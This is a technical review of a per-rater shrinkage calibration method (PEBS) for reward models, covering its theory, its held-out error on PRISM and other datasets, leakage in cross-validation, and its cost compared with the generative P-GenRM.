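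$$R_{\text{EB}} - R_{\text{oracle}} \le \frac{c}{J}\,R_{\text{oracle}} + E, \qquad c \le \tfrac{64}{3}(1+M)^2.$$

$M$ is a cap on the noise: no rater's sampling variance may exceed $M$ times $\tau^2$. The last term is

$$E = 2\tau^2 m\, e^{-a(J-1)/(1+M)^2},$$

where $m$ is the larger of 1 and $M$, and $a$ is a positive constant with no stated value. This exponential term covers the chance that the estimate of $\tau^2$ is wrong by more than half, and this chance falls quickly as the number of raters grows.

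The proof works because the expected error changes little near the best weight. For a rater with six ratings, a reward variance of 1 and a true slope variance $\tau^2$ of 26.2, overestimating $\tau^2$ by 50% changes the slope weight from 0.22 to 0.30 but raises the expected squared error by only 3.5%. For small mistakes, halving the mistake in $\tau^2$ cuts the extra error to about a quarter.

The guarantee is loose. With $M$ at about 4 and 1,394 raters, $c/J$ can be as high as 0.38, so the inequality allows an error 38% above the oracle's, plus the exponential term. With 100 raters, it allows more than six times the oracle's error. It mainly shows that the extra error from estimating $\tau^2$ disappears as the number of raters grows.

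It also depends on several assumptions:

- The true slopes are independent draws from a normal distribution.
- Each fitted slope is normally distributed around the true one, with a known sampling variance.
- The population slope is known.
- The estimate of $\tau^2$ comes from a separate group of raters.

Raj's implementation of PEBS on PRISM meets the last two conditions only approximately or not at all, because it estimates the population slope and $\tau^2$ from the same raters whose slopes it then shrinks. It also estimates the sampling variances, using one residual variance for everybody, although some people surely rate more erratically than others. The theorem covers only slopes. A similar argument should work for offsets, but Raj doesn't prove it.

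He uses a simulation to check the effect of estimating everything from the same raters. The artificial raters have the same numbers of ratings as PRISM's and a slope variance of 23.2, slightly different from the 26.2 he reports elsewhere. With 1,394 raters, the squared error was on average 0.2% above the oracle's, and 1.7% above it in the worst of 100 runs. With 100 raters, the average excess was about 4%, but in one run the error nearly doubled. For a dataset the size of PRISM, the simulation is more informative than the theorem. However, the artificial raters follow the model that PEBS assumes, so the simulation can't show how well PEBS works when real raters deviate from that model.

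### Could it calibrate a generative reward model?

PEBS needs only a number for each response, which doesn't have to come from a reward model. In some of his tests, Raj used the average log-probability that a language model assigned to the response. PEBS would therefore work with the totals that P-GenRM writes. Combining them is attractive because P-GenRM can change the ranking for a rater, which PEBS can't do, and PEBS uses the slider scores, which P-GenRM doesn't learn from.

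Generative scores vary from run to run, and this noise flattens the fitted slope. If true scores had a standard deviation of 1 across responses and the noise had a standard deviation of 0.5, the slope would be 80% of what it would be without noise. Averaging four runs per response would raise this to 94%. The flattening does no harm as long as predictions use the same number of runs as the calibration did, but a developer who later changed that number would have to refit the lines.

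Generative judges also produce many ties. Lyu and Thompson tested 33 configurations of language-model judges on workers' ratings of AI output. Llama-3.3-70B gave different scores to only 5.1% of the pairs that workers had scored differently. With so little variation in the input, $v_j$ and the slope weight are both close to zero, so PEBS could correct only the rater's average.

No published study appears to have applied PEBS, or any shrunken line for each rater, to a generative reward model. Raj's comparison includes an entry labelled P-GenRM, but it fits a line for each prototype and may not use written evaluations. The nearest test is *LLM-Rubric* (Hashemi, Eisner and colleagues, 2025), which had GPT-3.5 answer nine questions about conversations with a technical help system, such as whether the replies were concise and how satisfied the user would be. A small neural network, with some parameters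 shared by all judges and others specific to each judge, then converted the model's answer probabilities into predictions for each of 24 human judges. The training data contained 741 evaluations, about 31 per judge.

When the network received only GPT-3.5's answer on satisfaction, calibration lowered RMSE on 223 real conversations from 0.90 to 0.78, on a scale of 1 to 4. But predicting the same score for every conversation gave 0.82. Most of the apparent gain came from correcting a badly placed scale, and the score itself contained little information that a per-rater correction could use. With all nine answers, RMSE fell to 0.42, and removing the judge-specific parameters raised it to 0.60. This is good evidence that modelling the rater helps a generative evaluator. But the network can weight the nine answers differently for each judge, so it can change rankings and does much more than PEBS.

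Another of their experiments is closer to calibration after the fact. They gave a network without judge-specific parameters the judge's own answers to the other eight questions, then corrected its output for each judge with isotonic regression, which fits a curve that never decreases. RMSE fell from 0.389 to 0.302, compared with 0.289 for the fully personalised network, so a per-rater correction that preserves the ranking achieved most of the reduction in error. A real system wouldn't have the judge's own answers, and the correction used no shrinkage, but the result suggests that a simple correction can provide much of the benefit of personalisation when the underlying scores are good.

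Studies of automated judges have also fitted straight lines, but without modelling individual raters. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) reports that fitting a separate line for each scoring criterion gave no reliable improvement with fewer than about 40 human-rated items. The average PRISM rater has about 46 ratings, but some have as few as six, which is a reason to use shrinkage. *Two Ways to De-Bias an LLM-as-a-Judge* (Morandi, 2026) proposes the same kind of shrinkage as PEBS, but across criteria instead of raters. Its experiment doesn't test this because it has only one criterion.

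Morandi showed the limits of a straight line by building an artificial judge whose scores had a curved relationship to GPT-4's reference scores. With 100 examples, a line did about as well as a flexible curve. With 1,500, the curve's average error was 0.320 on a scale of 1 to 5, and the line's was 0.359. *Quantiles, Not Points* (2026) treats judges' scores as ordered categories, so the step from 7 to 8 need not equal the step from 8 to 9. No single rater provides enough data to fit a flexible curve, but a developer could fit one curve to everyone's ratings and then apply PEBS to its output.

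A direct test on P-GenRM wouldn't require new ratings, because PRISM already contains slider scores for the responses that Zhang and colleagues turned into pairs. One could run the released model on those responses, fit the lines to some of each rater's conversations and predict the scores in the others.

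## How much does per-rater calibration reduce held-out error, and where does it fail?

On PRISM, PEBS predicts held-out scores with an RMSE 8.58% lower than that of the population calibrator, which uses the same line to convert rewards into scores for every rater. The reduction falls to 5.88% when the held-out scores come from conversations that weren't used for calibration. Most of the reduction comes from correcting each rater's average score. PEBS gives a similar result on a second dataset of individual raters, but almost no improvement on a dataset of comparisons. With some reward models, it more than doubles the error in a test that doesn't involve individual raters.

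### The PRISM result

Raj tested PEBS on 1,394 raters with rewards from his fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B model. He used five-fold cross-validation, randomly splitting each rater's scores into five parts and predicting each part from a line fitted to the other four.

| Method | RMSE | Change from population calibrator |
|---|---|---|
| No calibration | 27.13 | +6.3% |
| Population calibrator | 25.52 | – |
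| Separate line for each rater | 23.73 | −7.02% |
| PEBS (lines with shrinkage) | 23.33 | −8.58% |

Fitting a separate line to each rater accounts for 1.79 of the 2.19 points that PEBS gains, and shrinkage adds the other 0.40. The gain from shrinkage is small but widespread, since PEBS beats the separate line for 77.3% of raters. Separate lines clearly helped on average, although Raj writes that they overfit and make held-out error worse. That may be true for raters with few ratings.

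The uncalibrated figure is hard to interpret. Raw rewards are centred near zero, so they would differ from scores on a 0 to 100 scale by much more than 27 points unless Raj had already rescaled them. The population calibrator is the more meaningful baseline.

An error of 23 points is still large. Raj also gives the gain as 0.075 standard deviations of the scores, which implies a standard deviation of about 29 points, so predicting the same score for every response would miss by about that much. The reward model with one line for all raters removes 3 or 4 of those points, and PEBS removes about 2 more. The benefit varies between raters with a standard deviation of about 4 points, so PEBS makes the predictions worse for a sizeable minority of raters.

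Raj's 95% confidence interval for the 8.58% gain, based on resampling the raters, is 7.59% to 9.42%. He also reports a gain of 6.96%, with an interval of 6.40% to 7.56%, for what he describes as a stricter split called "cluster-bootstrap-by-user". But a cluster bootstrap by user resamples raters, which measures uncertainty and doesn't change which scores are withheld. The two analyses probably average over raters differently, and because the intervals don't overlap, the choice of average matters more than either interval suggests.

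### What random folds can leak

Random folds put scores from the same conversation in both the fitting data and the held-out data. A PRISM conversation averages about 8.5 scored responses, all on one subject and, after the opening turn, from one model. Kirk and colleagues found that these later responses were more alike than the opening ones and that their scores were closer together. A frustrating subject or a good model can therefore lower or raise scores across a whole conversation.

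Suppose a rater has given 46 scores. In one conversation, about euthanasia, the model keeps refusing to answer, and the rater scores its responses 20 points below their usual level. When random folds withhold one of those scores, about six others from the same conversation remain among the 37 used for calibration. These lower the rater's average by about 3 points, bringing it closer to the withheld score. If the whole conversation is withheld, none of its low scores affect the average.

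Raj ran two stricter tests. In the first, he sorted each rater's scores by time and predicted the last 20% from the first 80%, and the gain was 7.55% (interval 6.82% to 8.71%). In the second, leave-one-conversation-out, he withheld all of a rater's scores from one conversation at a time, and the gain was 5.88% (interval 5.17% to 6.63%).

Less calibration data can't explain the drop to 5.88%. PRISM participants had about 5.3 conversations each, so withholding one leaves about 81% of the scores, compared with 80% in the five-fold test. By a rough calculation, the drop could be explained if each rater's scores varied between conversations with a standard deviation of 10 points. Raj's estimate for the differences between raters is similar, at 10.8 points.

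The time-based test probably leaks too. The last 20% of 46 scores is about nine, close to the length of one conversation. The cut will therefore usually fall in the middle of a conversation and leave that conversation's first scores in the calibration data.

The 5.88% reduction is the most relevant figure for a developer, because a returning user normally starts a new conversation. If the baseline error stays near 25.5, this is a reduction of 1.5 points. In Raj's comparison table, a prototype method has a larger gain on the same test. Even when whole conversations are withheld, some of the reward model's training pairs come from the withheld scores. This could raise or lower the measured gain, because the population calibrator uses the same reward model.

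### Offsets provide most of the gain

Raj also tested the two corrections separately. Under five-fold cross-validation, shrunken offsets alone reduce RMSE by 7.46%, and shrunken slopes alone reduce it by 0.74%.

| Correction | Random folds | Whole conversations withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Offset only | 7.46% | 4.70% |
| Offset and slope | 8.58% | 5.88% |
| Added by the slope (percentage points) | 1.12 | 1.18 |

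Raj puts the slope's contribution under random folds at 1.04 points, slightly less than the difference between his two figures. By either measure, the slope's contribution doesn't shrink when whole conversations are withheld, so the entire drop is in the offset's contribution. We would expect this if the leak comes from conversations with unusually high or low scores, because such a conversation changes a rater's average much more than it changes how strongly their scores respond to reward.

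The offset correction works because some raters give higher scores than others, so it would work just as well without a reward model. Raj found that the offset gain appears even after he shuffles the rewards, which removes any information they contain about the responses. With shuffled rewards, the best slope is close to zero, and the population calibrator predicts roughly the average score, say 65, for every response. For a rater who averages 80, a line near 80 still predicts better than one at 65.

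Adding one shrunken constant per rater would therefore give a developer 87% of the gain under random folds, or 80% with whole conversations withheld. This constant alone gives an RMSE of about 23.6, slightly better than the separate lines with a slope and an offset. It would help a system that has to predict actual ratings, but not one that only compares responses for the same rater.

For predicted choices, where only the slope matters, Raj reports that PEBS lowers the average negative log-likelihood by 5.7%. A test on the average change is significant ($p < 10^{-7}$). A rank-based test, which gives less weight to very large changes, is not significant ($p = 0.77$), consistent with the near-zero median change.

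Some of that improvement might not come from personalisation. If the population calibrator is generally overconfident, reducing every reward difference by the same factor would also lower the average error. The comparison is fair only if each method uses its own best conversion from points to probabilities.

### A second group of raters

The best replication uses data from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people rated how harmful 150 prompts were on a scale from 0 to 100. All raters saw the same examples of the two extremes, a question about the weather in Seattle (0) and a question about trafficking children (100). Raj reports that PEBS reduces RMSE by 9.66% on these ratings.

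This dataset avoids two of PRISM's weaknesses. All 100 people rated the same prompts, so a rater's high average can't come from seeing worse material, and the dataset has no conversations that could leak between folds. But with 150 ratings per person there is little need for shrinkage, so the result is stronger evidence for fitting a line to each rater than for shrinking those lines.

It isn't clear what the reward model scored in this test. Raj describes the data as ratings of prompt-response pairs, but Li and colleagues collected ratings of prompts alone, partly to keep the data independent of any particular language model.

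Correcting only the offset or only the slope made the error worse than the baseline here, yet correcting both gave the full gain. Raj concludes that both corrections are necessary. A simpler explanation is that this test did not subtract each rater's average reward. Suppose all the rewards are near 5, the population line is $40 + 4r$, and one rater's line is $10 + 10r$. At a reward of 5, both lines predict 60. Combining the rater's offset with the population's slope predicts 30, and combining the population's offset with the rater's slope predicts 90. Both combinations are wrong by 30 points even though the original lines agree. The mistake would do less damage on PRISM, because training kept that model's rewards close to zero.

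Li and colleagues provide independent evidence that a person's own ratings help predict their other ratings on this data. They showed GPT-4.1 a person's ratings of 100 prompts and asked it to predict that person's ratings of the other 50. The average error was 0.196 on a scale from 0 to 1. This was 23% lower than the error when they showed it everyone's average ratings instead, which was 0.254, about the same as with no examples. The result confirms that the raters differ in predictable ways, but it doesn't show how much a straight-line calibration could achieve, because a language model can learn which kinds of harm a person takes seriously as well as how they use the scale.

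The gain also held when Raj repeated the PRISM and PluriHarms tests with Qwen2.5-7B, a 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2 reward model and Llama-3.2-3B. PEBS reduced the error in all six combinations of model and dataset.

### Replications that aren't about raters

Raj's remaining replications group the data by something other than the rater. On OASST2, a collection of volunteer-written conversations, he groups messages by author and finds a gain of 1.21%. The confidence interval excludes zero, but a rank-based test across authors isn't significant.

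In OASST2, the second OpenAssistant release, people other than the author judged each message. *OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023) describes how the project merged several annotators' rankings of the replies to each prompt into one ranking. OASST2 stores only one user identifier with each message, that of its author, next to labels that combine several reviews. An offset for each author would therefore measure whether people judge that person's writing more favourably than the model predicts. The small gain is not good evidence either way about whether PEBS works for raters.

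HelpSteer2 is even less relevant to the question, because it doesn't identify its raters. Its responses are scored from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Raj treats these five attributes as if they were raters, and finds that PEBS reduces RMSE by 18.24%. As he acknowledges, this isn't evidence about differences between people. A response can be highly coherent and not at all complex, so one line for all five attributes is bound to fit badly. RMSE fell most for coherence (41%) and complexity (30%), presumably because their average scores are furthest from the rest.

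Raj also pools four datasets, with 195,963 observations in 13,755 groups, and reports a gain of 7.19%. PRISM and PluriHarms can supply only about 1,500 of those groups, so almost nine in ten are not individual raters.

### The coherence test

PEBS increased error the most in a test of whether the HelpSteer2 result carries over to other language models. Raj trained four models to predict coherence scores, then used PEBS to calibrate their output for the five attributes. As a control, he trained the same models on verbosity scores instead. The table shows how much PEBS reduced the error in predicting coherence, and negative numbers mean the error increased.

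| Language model | Trained on coherence | Trained on verbosity |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-medium-14B | +42.15% | +43.18% |
| Mistral-Small-22B | +19.99% | +41.83% |
| Yi-1.5-34B | −109.76% | +43.05% |
| Llama-3-8B | −171.16% | +42.53% |

A loss of 171% means the error was 2.7 times as large as with the population calibrator. For Yi it was 2.1 times as large. Raj had registered in advance that a loss on any of the models would limit his claim that the method transfers.

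He attributes them to an interaction between coherence training and dense architectures, in which every parameter is active for every input. But Phi-3-medium, which is also dense, gained 42%. PEBS also increased the error on verbosity by 33% to 84% for all four models trained on verbosity. It increased error in six of the eight cases where it calibrated the attribute that the model had been trained on. The losses seem more closely related to the trained attribute than to the architecture.

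The gains in the last column are also suspiciously similar. Four different models, none trained on coherence, improved by 42% to 43%. Their rewards probably contributed little, and most of the gain probably came from correcting the average coherence score, which calibration on shuffled rewards could also have done.

Raj observes that the coherence predictions of Llama and Yi were bunched together, with standard deviations of 0.23 and 0.32, compared with 0.47 for Mistral. This bunching makes fitted slopes unreliable, but shrinkage should then give those slopes almost no weight, so PEBS should do about as well as the population slope. Losses this large suggest that the variance estimates were wrong. With attributes in place of raters, PEBS has only five slopes from which to estimate how much slopes vary. Even 100 slopes were too few in one run of Raj's simulation.

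If the HelpSteer2 gains are weak evidence about people, so are these losses. But the losses do show that PEBS can perform far worse than the method it replaces, so a developer should compare the two on held-out ratings before using PEBS with a new reward model.

### Forecasting the gain from a pilot

Raj offers a formula that estimates the benefit before a developer collects a full set of ratings. It follows from the shrinkage weight. Ignoring a rater's offset costs the population calibrator an expected squared error of $\tau_\beta^2$, the variance of offsets across raters. PEBS reduces this to $(1-\omega)\tau_\beta^2$, where $\omega$ is the offset's weight, so it saves $\omega\,\tau_\beta^2$. The saving from slopes has the same form but is multiplied by the variance of the rewards, $v_j$, because an error in the slope matters more for responses far from the average reward. Averaged over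 $J$ raters, the expected saving is

$$\frac{1}{J}\sum_{j=1}^{J}\left[\tau_\alpha^2\, v_j\, g\!\left(\frac{n_j\tau_\alpha^2 v_j}{\sigma^2}\right) + \tau_\beta^2\, g\!\left(\frac{n_j\tau_\beta^2}{\sigma^2}\right)\right], \qquad g(r) = \frac{r}{1+r}.$$

The function $g$ is the shrinkage weight written in terms of the signal-to-noise ratio $r$. As before, $n_j$ is the number of ratings, $\sigma^2$ is the residual variance and $\tau_\alpha^2$ is the variance of slopes.

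If every rater has 46 ratings and the reward variance is 1, Raj's PRISM estimates give weights of 0.91 for offsets and 0.69 for slopes. Offsets should then reduce squared error by about 105 and slopes by about 18, or 123 in total. The population calibrator's squared error is $25.52^2 = 651$, so the forecast reduction is 19%.

Raj says that this division gives the reduction in RMSE, but he leaves out a square root. The forecast for RMSE is $1 - \sqrt{1-0.19}$, or about 10%. His published forecast for PRISM is 8.43%, much closer to 10% than to the 19% given by the division alone, so his code probably does the conversion correctly.

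A developer can change $n_j$ to see whether more ratings are worth collecting. On the same assumptions, the forecast is 5.5% with six ratings per person, 8.5% with 20 and 10.9% with 144, so most of the benefit comes from the first 20 ratings.

| Dataset | Grouped by | Forecast | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | Rater | 8.43% | 8.58% |
| PluriHarms | Rater | 8.81% | 8.64% |
| OASST2 | Author | 8.37% | 8.33% |
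| SHP (Reddit posts) | Subreddit | 8.00% | 8.00% |
| MultiPref | Rater | 17.96% | 0.47% |

The first four forecasts are within 0.2 points of the result. Raj notes that the SHP match is uninformative because its 18 groups are so large that the weights are all close to 1. The OASST2 gain is 8.33% here and 1.21% in the replication because Raj used a different predictor, set of authors and way of withholding data.

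The formula assumes that a rater's errors are independent, but they aren't within a conversation. Its predicted gain therefore applies to random splits, and the 8.43% it predicts on PRISM is about 2.5 points too high for new conversations. Because every term in the formula is zero or positive, it also can't predict a loss like the one on Llama-3-8B.

MultiPref contains comparisons between pairs of responses rather than scores for single responses. According to *ResponseRank* (2025), it has 10,461 pairs, each judged four times by annotators from a pool of 227. The judgments are ordinal, meaning their order is known but the distances between them aren't. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026) codes judgments of which response is more helpful as 1, 0.5, 0, −0.5 or −1, which assumes equal steps.

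Raj blames the failed forecast on these ordinal data, which violate the assumption that differences between raters are normally distributed. That explanation seems incomplete, because the formula uses only variances and doesn't require a normal distribution. It may matter more that the ratings are comparisons. A rater's average judgment then measures a leaning towards the first or second response, which probably differs little between people if the order is random. The offset, which provides most of the gain on PRISM, would have almost nothing to correct. This would explain the observed gain of 0.47%, but not why the estimated variances were large enough to produce a forecast of 17.96%. Too few ratings is an unlikely reason, since the annotators averaged about 184 judgments each.

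Raj says the gap between forecast and result is a correct sign that the model doesn't fit. But the gap appears only after running PEBS. A developer who had only the forecasts would have picked MultiPref as the most promising of the five datasets. A pilot with enough ratings to estimate the variances is also large enough to test PEBS directly, by withholding some of each rater's conversations. The formula is more useful after that test, for estimating how much the gain would grow with more ratings per person.

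## Which approach predicts held-out ratings better, and what does each cost?

Raj ran the only direct comparison, on PRISM with whole conversations withheld. A prototype method reduced RMSE by 8.13%, compared with 5.88% for PEBS. He labels the prototype method P-GenRM, but it doesn't appear to be the published system. No published study seems to have measured how well P-GenRM's written evaluations predict numerical ratings. The difference in computation is clearer, since PEBS applies one multiplication and one addition to an existing reward, while P-GenRM writes between one and 24 evaluations for each pair of responses in the settings whose running times its developers report.

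### One comparison, on one dataset

Raj compares the approaches in an appendix. His table puts results from two different tests in the same column, so it helps to separate them.

| Method | Random folds | Whole conversations withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Separate line for each rater | 7.02% | not reported |
| Shrunken offset only | 7.46% | 4.70% |
| PEBS | 8.58% | 5.88% |
| Prototype method | not reported | 8.13% |

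All the figures are reductions in RMSE relative to the population calibrator. Only the right-hand column compares PEBS with the prototype method, and in that matched test PEBS's reduction was 2.25 percentage points smaller. Comparing PEBS's best-known figure, 8.58%, with the prototype method's 8.13% would wrongly suggest that PEBS was slightly better. This mistake is easy to make because Raj's abstract gives the 8.58% without mentioning the comparison, though he acknowledges in his discussion of limitations that the prototype method did better.

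The difference is small in rating points. If the population calibrator's RMSE were 25.52, as it is under random folds, PEBS would have an RMSE of 24.02 and the prototype method 23.45, a gap of about 0.6 points on a 100-point scale. The calibrator's actual RMSE on this test may be somewhat different, but any value between 24 and 27 gives a gap of 0.5 to 0.6 points.

The 8.13% has no confidence interval. The interval for PEBS runs from 5.17% to 6.63%, and if one for the 8.13% were about as wide, chance differences between raters would be unlikely to explain the gap. But such an interval wouldn't account for choices made in building the prototypes, such as how many to use. If Raj tried several numbers of prototypes and reported the best result, 8.13% is probably a little too high.

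### What did the prototype method do?

The table describes the method as "prototype clustering + per-prototype OLS" (ordinary least squares). So it sorts the data into clusters and fits a straight line to each. The published P-GenRM writes evaluations instead of fitting lines. The paper doesn't explain what the clusters contain, how many there are, or which model supplied the rewards. Raj refers readers to a released bundle of files for the details of several other tests, and the missing details of this one would also have to come from its code.

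His rule for choosing competing methods also suggests that he adapted P-GenRM. He leaves out methods whose published tests used a different objective or metric, because their numbers wouldn't be comparable. That rule would exclude P-GenRM as published, since Zhang and colleagues report pair accuracy and rank correlation but not RMSE.

It isn't obvious how any such method could beat PEBS by so much. Most of PEBS's gain comes from accounting for how strict each rater is. P-GenRM's own prototypes group descriptions of what people want, so a line for each prototype would capture strictness only if strict raters also had distinctive tastes. Clusters based on how people score would capture strictness better, but they would use much the same information as PEBS, and giving everyone in a cluster the same line would normally lose some of it.

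A rough calculation from Raj's variance estimates supports the same conclusion. On the illustrative baseline, the prototype method's mean squared error is about 27 lower than PEBS's (550 against 577). Withholding one conversation leaves a typical rater with about 37 scores for calibration. With that many scores, the variance estimates imply that error in estimating the rater's line adds about 23 to PEBS's squared error, 13 from the offset and 10 from the slope. A method that used every rater's true line would therefore still have a higher error than the prototype method, at about 554.

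That calculation ignores changes in a rater's scores from one conversation to the next. If those changes have a standard deviation of 10 points, as PEBS's smaller gain on new conversations suggests, the 23 becomes roughly 39. The prototype method would then have to use the same ratings to remove about 70% of the error that remains in PEBS's estimates of the lines. This is possible, especially if many raters have far fewer than 37 scores, but it seems more likely that something else differs between the two methods.

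The prototype method's lines could depend on the subject of the conversation. In the published system, the same person can belong to different prototypes for different prompts. If the prototype method kept that feature, its line for conversations about abortion, for example, could predict lower scores than its line for conversations about music. PEBS can't do this because it has only one line per rater. The prototype method would then have an advantage, although a developer could get some of the same benefit without prototypes by adding the subject to the population calibrator.

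The rewards might also differ. If the lines used scores from P-GenRM and PEBS used rewards from the Qwen model, the comparison would reflect the quality of the reward models as well as the quality of the corrections.

Alternatively, information from the withheld conversations may have leaked into the prototypes. To prevent this, both the line fitting and the clustering must exclude the withheld conversation, which means repeating the clustering for each one. Raj calls his test strict but doesn't say whether he repeated the clustering.

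Without more detail, we can learn little from the 8.13% about Zhang and colleagues' system. If there was no leak, the figure suggests that a straight line for each rater leaves a fair amount of predictable variation unexplained.

The uncertainty also affects the comparison of compute. A method that looks up a cluster and applies that cluster's line needs only slightly more compute than PEBS. P-GenRM's running times are for a different procedure, so it would be wrong to say that a developer can gain the extra 2.25 points by spending more compute on written evaluations.

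### Why the headline results can't be ranked

Zhang and colleagues report an average improvement of 2.31 percentage points in pair accuracy over the best earlier personalised method, while Raj reports an 8.58% reduction in RMSE compared with a single line for all raters. Raj used 1,394 PRISM participants and all their scores, while the P-GenRM tests used at most 720 participants and only pairs on which language models disagreed. One team started from Llama 3.1 and the other from Qwen2.5.

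On PRISM, PEBS has a pair accuracy of 68.34%, and P-GenRM has 68.06% in its best setting. These figures aren't directly comparable because PEBS's comes from unfiltered pairs, mostly from raters in the reward model's own training data.

For choices between responses, however, the two methods can be compared more fairly without running PEBS. PEBS preserves the ranking of responses, so adding it to the pooled model in the P-GenRM tests would have left that model's score on PRISM at 63.27%. P-GenRM scored 65.32% with one evaluation and 68.06% with 24. Subject to the doubts about those tests, P-GenRM is the better option for a system that has to pick between responses.

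P-GenRM has no rating-prediction result to compare with the Qwen model's RMSE of 25.52. Its total scores run from 1 to 10 for a single evaluation and up to 20 when similar raters' scores are added. These scores would have to be mapped to the rating scale, with at least a population line, before anyone could calculate a meaningful RMSE, and it isn't known whether that RMSE would be better or worse than the Qwen model's.

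### What each method requires

The table describes PEBS as Raj applied it to PRISM, and P-GenRM as Zhang and colleagues published it. Neither paper covers upkeep, so the entries on it are based on how the methods work.

| | PEBS | P-GenRM |
|---|---|---|
| Training | One scalar reward model, then a formula for the lines | Three training stages, then the prototypes |
| Training hardware | About 75 minutes on an H100 GPU for a 7B model | 8 GPUs for the 8B model, 32 for the 70B model; time not reported |
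| Other models | None | o3 for example evaluations, a judge during reinforcement learning, an embedding model |
| Input from each rater | An identifier and numerical scores | Past choices as text, three per evaluation |
| Stored for each rater | Two numbers, plus past scores for refitting | Past choices, and embedded descriptions of preferences |
| Work for a new response | One pass through the reward model, one multiplication, one addition | One to 24 written evaluations per pair in the timed settings |
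| After a new rating | Refit one line | Add the choice to the history |
| After a change of model | Rescore old responses and refit all the lines | Rewrite the descriptions and rebuild the prototypes |
| Output a person can inspect | A slope and an offset | A persona, weighted criteria and scores |

A developer who already has a scalar reward model can add PEBS without training anything. The 75 minutes in the table is the time Raj spent fine-tuning the reward model itself with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. P-GenRM replaces the reward model, so adopting it means training a new one. The total compute this takes is unknown, because Zhang and colleagues give the number of GPUs but not the hours.

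The type of feedback available may rule out one method before a developer compares their costs. PEBS needs numerical ratings, so a developer couldn't fit it to Chatbot Arena's pairwise choices. A product that asks users to rate single answers from one to five stars collects ratings for PEBS but no pairs for P-GenRM. PRISM is unusual in supplying both ratings and pairs.

Both approaches need little storage. A PEBS line is two numbers, and five running totals are enough to update it: the number of ratings and the sums of the rewards, the scores, the squared rewards, and the products of each reward and its score. A new rating changes these totals, and a short formula gives the new line. The population slope and the variances also change slightly, but a developer could refresh those weekly or monthly.

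The totals become useless when the reward model changes, because they contain the old model's rewards. The developer must then run the new model on every response that people have already rated (about 68,000 for PRISM), which is possible only if the responses were saved.

P-GenRM stores a list of numbers for each description, which also takes little space. PRISM's 7,700 or so descriptions would fit in a few tens of megabytes. What the records reveal matters more than their size. A slope and an offset show that someone is a strict or generous rater. P-GenRM keeps what people asked and which answers they liked, and its prototype-level scaling puts one person's past choices into the prompt when it evaluates responses for someone else. If a user asked to see the evaluations behind a score, some of the text would be about other people. A developer would need permission to use the data this way,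 or have to rely on individual-level scaling alone.

P-GenRM also has many more settings than PEBS, which estimates its variances from the data and has almost nothing to tune. Zhang and colleagues name twelve for the rewards, the prototypes and the scaling alone, including the number of past choices, the number of prototypes and the two penalties that hold each prototype in place. They tested different values for some of these settings, and a new group of users might need different values again.

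### How 24 evaluations take only 1.6 times as long as one

Zhang and colleagues timed the 8B version of P-GenRM on the Chatbot Arena test set, using eight A100 GPUs. Scoring the whole set took 14 minutes 16 seconds with one evaluation per pair, and 18 minutes 22 seconds with eight evaluations for the rater and four for similar raters (Ind-8, Pro-4). With 16 for the rater and eight for similar raters (Ind-16, Pro-8), it took 23 minutes 5 seconds, which is 1.6 times as long as the single-evaluation run for 24 times as many evaluations.

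Part of the reason is that a language model produces text one token (a short piece of text, often a word) at a time, and for each token the GPU has to read all the model's weights from memory. An 8B model's weights take up about 16 gigabytes at the usual precision. Reading them takes the same time whether the GPU is extending one text or 24, so a GPU that would otherwise be idle while it reads from memory can write the extra evaluations in almost no extra time.

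All evaluations for the same rater start from the same prompt, so the model also saves computation by processing it once and reusing the result. Evaluations for similar raters can't fully share this prompt because each rater has different past choices. Ind-16 with Pro-8 therefore appears to need nine different prompts, one for the rater and eight for the similar raters.

Computation grows much faster than elapsed time. For illustration, the table assumes a 2,000-token prompt and a 600-token evaluation.

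| Setting | Prompts | Evaluations | Tokens processed per pair | Time for the test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One evaluation | 1 | 1 | 2,600 | 14:16 |
| Ind-8, Pro-4 | 5 | 12 | 17,200 | 18:22 |
| Ind-16, Pro-8 | 9 | 24 | 32,400 | 23:05 |
| Ind-32 | 1 | 32 | 21,200 | not reported |

On these assumptions, the best setting processes about 12 times as many tokens as a single evaluation. The measured times support the view that the GPUs could absorb this only because they had spare capacity. The first evaluation took 856 seconds, while each extra one added about 22 seconds between one and 12 evaluations and about 24 seconds between 12 and 24. More than 13 of the first evaluation's 14 minutes therefore seem to depend little on how many evaluations P-GenRM writes.

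Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the time to processing the long prompts, which is hard to reconcile with their figures. The best setting adds eight new prompts and 23 evaluations, which together took an extra 529 seconds. If the similar raters' prompts are about as long as the rater's own and the server had to process each one, a prompt can't have added much more than a minute to the total. Loading the model, or sending too few requests at once to keep eight GPUs busy, would better explain the fixed part of the running time.

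If the test set has 284 pairs, a single evaluation took about 3 elapsed seconds, or 24 GPU-seconds, per pair. The best setting took 39 GPU-seconds, or 1.6 times as many. A server handling many pairs at once would probably use fewer GPU-seconds per pair because its GPUs would be idle less. But it would have less spare capacity for the extra evaluations, so the ratio would rise from 1.6 towards the 12 in the table. A developer who scores millions of responses should plan for a ratio closer to 12.

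Ind-16 with Pro-8 is about as accurate as Ind-32, and Zhang and colleagues describe it as more efficient because it uses 24 evaluations instead of 32. The model generates eight fewer evaluations but has to read eight more prompts for the similar raters. Ind-16 with Pro-8 therefore processes fewer tokens only if a prompt is shorter than an evaluation, and Zhang and colleagues say that their prompts are long. Ind-32 could still take longer to run, since generating a token uses the hardware less efficiently than reading one, but they give no running time for Ind-32.

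P-GenRM needs a preference description for the new prompt before it can look for similar raters, so in a live system those raters' evaluations can't begin until the description is finished. The published times might not include this further delay if the descriptions for the test set were already stored.

### Compared with other models

Writing more evaluations with a small model appears quicker than using a large one. Zhang and colleagues gave untrained Llama models the same kind of prompt, and the 8B model took 14 minutes 6 seconds while the 70B model took 39 minutes 17 seconds. They don't report a time for the 70B version of P-GenRM. If it is slower than the 8B version by a similar factor, a single evaluation would take about 40 minutes, much longer than the 8B version takes to write 24.

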